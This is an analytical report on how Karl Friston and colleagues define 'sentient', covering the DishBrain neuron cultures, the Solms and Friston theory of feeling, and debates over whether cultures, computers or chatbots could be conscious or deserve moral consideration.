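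Two other tasks show the same mechanisms without the neurons. In a maze, the agent visited every location before returning to any, simply because unvisited places were informative. The other task was a version of the Tower of Hanoi that involves rearranging coloured balls on three towers. An agent with preferences but no intended state failed whenever the solution took five moves or more, but with an intended state it solved all 100 problems.

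Friston and colleagues conclude that the cultures may be sentient but not intentional, since no culture ever played fluently. The simulation shows that an agent that plans only one step ahead can produce short rallies, but it is poor evidence that the cultures plan. The researchers did not fit the program to recordings from the cultures or run a reactive player for comparison. They mention that a player could simply keep the paddle under the ball, and reply that their program does not play that way, but this does not show how the cultures play.

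They also argue that reinforcement learning cannot explain the cultures' behaviour, because nobody knows what a culture finds rewarding, so nobody can reward it. This doesn't follow, because if the random pulses disrupt connections, as the DishBrain team suggested, they work as a punishment whether or not anyone knew that beforehand.

The paper is mostly careful about feeling. Whether the subjective side of sentience can be treated in the same way "remains to be seen". But the conclusion describes sentient agents as "aware of the consequences of their actions", which readers could take to mean that these agents have feelings, the interpretation the earlier caveat was meant to prevent.

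### One word, four definitions

By the end of 2023, Friston and overlapping groups of co-authors had used four different tests for "sentient". None of their papers compares all four, as this report does below. Answers marked "stated" are the researchers' own; the others are inferences from the wording of the definitions.

| Test | Thermostat | Model-free learner | Neuronal culture | Active-inference program |
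|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020: responsive to sensory impressions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| DishBrain, 2022: responsive "through adaptive internal processes" | No | Yes | Yes (stated) | Yes, if it learns |
| White paper, 2022: explicit beliefs and planning | No | No | Unclear | Yes (stated) |
| 2023: plans by predicting what it will sense | No (stated) | No (stated) | Perhaps (stated) | Yes (stated) |

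The DishBrain row is the least certain. If the test includes Kagan and colleagues' further requirement that the system infer what its actions will do, the model-free learner fails and it becomes doubtful whether the culture passes.

A thermostat is sentient by the 2020 definition, but its behaviour is not sentient by the 2023 one. A reader who learns the word from one paper will therefore misread the next, although Friston could say that the definitions don't conflict, because one describes a property of systems and the other a kind of behaviour. The 2023 definition is better because an experiment could show that a system fails it, but the neuronal culture that caused the controversy no longer clearly passes.

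### Does a culture infer anything?

Whether the DishBrain culture passes depends on whether it predicts the results of its actions or only behaves as if it did. In a program, one can check this by changing a stored probability. If the program stores a probability of 0.8 that the ball is on the left, changing that number to 0.2 will make its next move go the other way. Nobody has found a comparable quantity in DishBrain.

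Jelle Bruineberg, Krzysztof Dołęga, Joe Dewhurst and Manuel Baltieri raised a more general version of this problem in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022). A scientist can find a Markov blanket around any variable in a statistical model, and a different model of the same system may put it somewhere else. Bruineberg and colleagues call this a Pearl blanket. Friston's theory requires a real boundary across which the organism itself makes inferences, which they call a Friston blanket. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets does not establish that Friston blankets exist without further philosophical premises. For instance, a hydrologist can estimate upstream rainfall from a river's level, but it doesn't follow that the river is estimating anything.

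Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston answered this kind of criticism in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (2022). They argue that the free energy principle is a scientist's model of systems that look as though they model their surroundings, and that one can use it without mistaking the model for the system. Friston and colleagues mostly keep to this account in the 2023 paper, where they write that internal states "look as if they track" the statistics of the outside world, and that one "can" describe a network as minimizing free energy.

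Friston's side has a stronger reply, that the description can be used to make predictions. Isomura and colleagues (2023) stimulated cultured rat neurons with mixtures of two hidden signals. They used the early responses to work out which generative model the network would have if it were minimizing free energy. As Friston and colleagues point out, this approach quantitatively predicted the later changes in activity and connection strength. This makes the description more than a figure of speech. But just as predicting a planet's orbit doesn't show that the planet is calculating, predicting these changes doesn't show that the cells represent probabilities.

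The "as if" reply is a better defence of the free energy principle than of the word "sentient". Friston and colleagues want a "bright line" between behaviour that rests on predicted consequences and behaviour that does not. If inference is only a way of describing the culture, then which side of the line the culture falls on depends on how it is described.

Testing whether DishBrain plans or acts from habit could settle more than choosing how to describe it. Animal psychologists separate planning from habit by changing the value of an outcome. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unpleasant somewhere else, and then see whether the rat presses less before the lever delivers any more food. If it does, it was probably anticipating the food. Researchers could test DishBrain similarly by pairing the signal for a hit with random pulses outside the game, then restarting the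 game without any feedback. A culture that predicts the consequences of its movements should stop seeking hits at once, whereas one that has only acquired a habit should continue. The 2022 experiments changed the feedback only during play, so their results cannot be used to distinguish planning from habit.

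## Whether updating beliefs is enough for feeling: the argument up to 2026

Even a culture that passed a test for planning might feel nothing. The most serious complaint about Friston's vocabulary is that it hides this gap. Written out for the DishBrain cultures, the suspect argument runs:

1. The culture updates its beliefs in response to sensory input.
2. Anything that updates its beliefs in response to sensory input is sentient.
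3. Anything sentient can feel, and so has some claim to moral consideration.
4. Therefore the culture can feel, and has some claim to moral consideration.

The first premise is disputed because it is unclear whether cultures literally infer anything. The larger problem is that "sentient" changes meaning between the second and third premises. If it means "responsive", the second premise is true more or less by definition, but the third implies that everything responsive can feel, including thermostats. If it means "able to feel", the third premise is plausible, but the second becomes a bold theory of consciousness that needs evidence.

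One could accuse Friston of making this argument himself, of holding a theory of consciousness that depends on it, or of choosing words that lead others to make it. The record supports these accusations to different degrees.

### Does Friston argue this way?

Friston mostly does not claim that updating beliefs is enough for feeling. In 2018 he called viruses sentient but denied that they are conscious, and both the 2020 definition and the white paper's footnote distinguish sentience from experience. In *The neural correlates of consciousness under the free energy principle*, Wiese and Friston (2021) say that minimizing free energy is necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. They call it a trivial condition, because every self-organizing system that persists meets it.

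Friston said much the same in *If I Exist, I Have Adapted* (2026), an interview with the writer Tony Sobrado, where he called the free energy principle "not a theory of consciousness". He does not expect thermostats, viruses or small insects to have subjective experience. Yet in 2023 he gave insects as his example of animals that might show sentient behaviour, so he evidently doesn't accept that everything sentient can feel.

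Friston tells Sobrado that he reads everything, including consciousness, as a process of inference, and the 2020 paper describes qualia as Bayesian beliefs. These remarks imply that all experience is inference. It does not follow that all inference from sensory input is experience, as the suspect argument requires.

Friston has nevertheless worked on theories of consciousness. *The inner screen model of consciousness* (Ramstead, Albarracin and colleagues, 2023), which he co-wrote with six others, applies the free energy principle directly to conscious experience. Any such theory has to explain which inferences come with experience, and why.

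### From body temperature to feeling

Friston's most ambitious answer is in *How and Why Consciousness Arises* (Solms and Friston, 2018), whose abstract offers "sufficient conditions for attributing feeling to being". The paper addresses what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem, which is why physical processes come with any experience at all. Solms and Friston think researchers have made the problem harder by starting with vision, because a brain can process an image that nobody consciously sees. They start instead with affect, meaning feelings such as hunger, cold and fear, because hunger that nobody feels hardly seems like hunger.

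Their neurological evidence concerns the arousal system of the upper brainstem. Small injuries there can abolish consciousness, while even large injuries to the cortex remove only some aspects of it. This shows that people need the arousal system to be conscious, but not that feeling arises there. Children born without a cortex are better evidence, because they show a full range of basic emotions. But doctors observe only these children's emotional behaviour, and whether a given kind of behaviour implies feeling is the question at issue.

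The theoretical part begins with the fact that a human body must stay between about 36.5 and 37.5°C to survive. Departures from the expected range raise free energy. Solms and Friston say that an expected rise in free energy simply is bad from the organism's point of view, and an expected fall simply is good. They call this "proto-mental" and add a further element, precision.

Precision is the reliability a system assigns to a signal, or the inverse of the signal's variance. Write $e$ for the prediction error and $\omega$ for the precision. Under simplifying assumptions, and leaving out a constant,

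$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\omega e^2 - \ln \omega\right)$$

An organism can lower free energy by acting or by revising its predictions, as before, but also by adjusting the precision $\omega$. Suppose body temperature usually differs from the prediction by half a degree. The precision that minimizes free energy is then $1/e^2$, or 4, and free energy is −0.19 (it can be negative because of the missing constant). On a very hot day the error grows to two degrees. If precision stays at 4, free energy rises to 7.31. If the organism lowers precision to 0.25, in effect losing confidence that things will turn out as expected, free energy falls to 1.19.

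Solms and Friston identify consciousness with this adjustment of precision. In their account, a loss of confidence feels bad and a recovery feels good. They also explain why evolution might have favoured such feelings. An overheated animal sweats automatically, but sweating can cool it only so far. After that it must act, perhaps in a situation for which it has no reflex, and feeling lets it judge from moment to moment whether its choice is working.

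Solms and Friston's account may well be right about what feelings do, but it is less convincing about why anything is felt. A navigation program that estimates how noisy its own sensors are also adjusts precision, and few people would say that it feels uncertain. Solms and Friston would answer that the program is not alive and has no vital needs. That excludes the program, but they would still have to explain why having needs should turn a calculation into a feeling.

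They also concede that unconscious signals could conceivably have done the same job if evolution had taken another route. If so, doing the job is not sufficient for feeling. They reply that mammals do use feelings, which is a reasonable claim about mammals but weaker than the one in their abstract.

One of the paper's referees objected that the argument rests on functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays, and that the hard problem challenges exactly this view. Solms and Friston reply that feeling is less separable from its function than seeing is. But their use of "affect" has the same problem as "sentient". They define it as the means by which organisms register their own states, which describes a function, but also treat it as necessarily felt. At the crucial step they write that the organism recognizes changes in uncertainty because these are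 "interoceptively inferred [= felt]" (interoception is sensing the inside of one's own body). Here they assume that inferring these changes in this way is the same as feeling them, which is the claim they needed to argue for.

This is a gap in the theory, not the suspect argument. Solms and Friston deny that every system with a Markov blanket has feelings, and say that protozoa have affect only in the technical sense. Their theory doesn't need the word "sentient", but like other functional theories of consciousness, it has to explain how function gives rise to feeling, and nobody has done that yet.

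According to Closer To Truth's *Solms's Affect as the Hidden Spring of Consciousness*, the decisive test of the theory would be to engineer an artificially conscious system. That seems unlikely to settle the matter, because the engineers would still have to find out whether their machine felt anything.

Friston's 2026 account, like the 2018 paper, holds that updating beliefs is not enough for feeling, but it sets different requirements. He told Sobrado that a subject must model the consequences of its actions and must also model itself as the one acting, which normally takes a model with several layers. He adds that without other agents there would be no need for subjective experience, since a self serves to tell "I did that" from "you did that". This fits badly with the 2018 paper, in which even a solitary animal needs feelings to cope with thirst. The earlier account may be about bare feeling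 and the later one about self-awareness, and Friston does say "this kind of consciousness" when he excludes insects. But the two accounts cannot both be right about subjective experience in general.

### Being a conscious system or simulating one

In their 2021 paper, Wiese and Friston also argue that the right computations are not enough for consciousness, because the right kind of system must carry them out.

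They imagine a digital assistant good enough to pass a version of the Turing test. It would go on existing even if it answered every question with nonsense, but an animal that consistently misjudged its surroundings would soon die. The animal's existence depends on its inferences in a way that the assistant's does not.

Wiese and Friston also compare how causes and effects flow in organisms and in computers. A computer that simulates an organism stores numbers for the organism's internal states, its Markov blanket and its surroundings. In the simulation these affect one another across a boundary, but in the hardware every influence goes through the central processor. The computer can switch from simulating a bacterium to simulating a bat without any matching change in its own physical boundary. Wiese and Friston conclude that a desktop PC might simulate consciousness but will probably never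 be conscious. A silicon machine could still qualify if its own physical states played the roles that appear in the computation. A brain cut off from its senses and muscles could also qualify, if it would resume its exchange with the world once reconnected.

This reverses the ranking of some earlier examples. The simulated Pong player of 2023 is a clear case of sentient behaviour by Friston's definition that year, but on an ordinary computer it only simulates an agent. A DishBrain culture comes closer because its neurons are the internal states, but the nutrients in the dish keep it alive whether or not it returns the ball.

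Wiese and Friston have found a real difference between brains and ordinary computers, but they haven't shown that experience depends on it. Someone who thinks the right computations are enough for feeling can ask why sending signals through a processor should prevent it. The 2021 paper has no experiment that bears on this question, and it is hard to think of one.

### What blindsight shows

The DishBrain team uses blindsight as its own example of sentience without consciousness. *Neurons Embodied in a Virtual World* (Kagan, Duc and colleagues, 2022) replies to an ethics paper on brain organoids by Sawai and colleagues, which used "sentient" to mean phenomenally conscious. People with blindsight can process visual information and act on it while reporting no conscious experience of the stimulus. Kagan, Duc and colleagues say such people have visual sentience without the corresponding experience.

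Blindsight does show that a brain can respond to something without experiencing it. But a person with blindsight is awake, hears the experimenter's instructions and may feel bored. The person is therefore a responsive system that can feel, which is consistent with the third premise of the suspect argument. Refuting that premise requires a system that responds but feels nothing, so a thermostat is a better example than any patient.

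Blindsight doesn't help much with cultures either. Researchers believe that patients with blindsight lack visual experience mainly because the patients say so, and cultures can't give such reports.

Sawai and colleagues had proposed using the perturbational complexity index, which scores how complex the brain's electrical response to a magnetic pulse is. Kagan and colleagues make a stronger point here, objecting that a system could score highly through sentience alone. Disturbing an ants' nest makes its pattern of activity more complex, but this doesn't show that the nest as a whole is conscious. They warn that arguing from the index to consciousness risks equivocation. The warning is fair, but their own preprint, with "exhibit sentience" in its title, was already circulating by then.

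### Should anyone be cautious?

If feeling is what matters morally, calling a neuron culture "sentient" in Friston's sense does not determine how we should treat it. Both sides of the ethical debate over DishBrain accept this but disagree about what to do while nobody knows whether such systems feel.

Kagan and colleagues oppose precautionary restrictions on organoid research. They see no clear evidence that organoids are conscious, and they worry that restrictions would prolong experiments on far more complex animals. They compare the most complex organoids to arthropods, and flat cultures like DishBrain to hydrozoans, relatives of jellyfish. They also see no reason to give cells extra protection merely for being human, since human and mouse neurons differed only slightly at Pong. These are good arguments against a ban. But they also describe organoids as a research model that "does not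 experience suffering". They cannot know this if, as they argue, the field lacks adequate tests for consciousness.

The ethicists Stephen Milford, David Shaw and Georg Starke are more cautious. In *Playing Brains* they use the DishBrain team's framework, the free energy principle, and ask what follows if Solms and Friston are right about feeling. They conclude that DishBrain may not be phenomenally conscious but that refined versions "very possibly may be", and might then suffer. They doubt the complexity index could settle the question. DishBrain probably has too few neurons for the test, and infants score differently from adults, so nobody would know how to interpret a result.

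DishBrain's training method lends some support to this worry. On Solms and Friston's account, rising uncertainty feels bad, and DishBrain trains its cultures by giving them unpredictable stimulation after every miss. If a culture could feel, its training would probably be unpleasant. But they tie feeling to an organism's regulation of its own vital needs, and the game gives the current cultures no such needs to regulate. A successor that had to keep its own temperature or nutrient supply within limits would be a more serious case.

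The argument depends on an unproven theory, so it can't show that any future culture will suffer, but a realistic chance of suffering is enough to justify caution. Researchers could take measures well short of a ban, such as using milder feedback where it works, although the 2022 feedback test suggests that cultures might then learn less.

### "Rights or sentience"

The charge that Friston's wording misleads people is the hardest to answer, because he doesn't keep to his own definition. In 2018 he called a virus a sentient creature, but that same year he and Solms wrote of a "sentient self" in a passage about feelings.

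In *The Infinity of the Brain and the Void of the Machine* (July 2026), Prakash and Friston argue that chatbots have no world model and therefore no inner life. They write that one cannot hand a machine "rights or sentience" without first asking whether it can act, predict, be corrected and bear the consequences, which they say is the standard active inference sets. "Sentience" can hardly mean responsiveness here, because a thermostat is responsive without anyone having to grant it that, and responsiveness has no obvious connection with rights.

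If the bar is only a necessary condition, it rules out some machines but doesn't settle whether the rest qualify. But readers could easily take it as sufficient and conclude that a machine which performs active inference deserves rights. That would repeat the suspect argument, and the essay contains no warning against it.

Its argument against chatbots is also hasty. A language model that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again is acting and correcting itself, at least within a task, even if its weights stay the same. Both writers have a professional interest in the comparison. Friston is chief scientist at Stanhope AI, and Ayush Prakash is chief of staff at a company developing a different kind of AI.

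Other work on the free energy principle still uses the weak sense. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) explains in a footnote that a sentient thing has sensory states that couple it to its surroundings, and one can describe it as behaving adaptively in accordance with them. This adds adaptive behaviour to the 2020 definition but still doesn't require experience. It also leaves open whether the thing really infers anything, because it refers to how one can describe the thing.

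In ethics, "sentience" usually means feeling, as it does in Birch's *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), a book on humans, other animals and AI. Readers who apply Friston's definition to that literature will misunderstand what is at stake.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, and that computation may not be a sufficient basis for it. He thinks real artificial consciousness is unlikely on the current course, but more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. On Seth's view, a machine built from living neurons would be a more serious candidate than a chatbot. The paper lists active inference and the free energy principle among its keywords, so one can evidently draw on the theory and still ask directly about consciousness.
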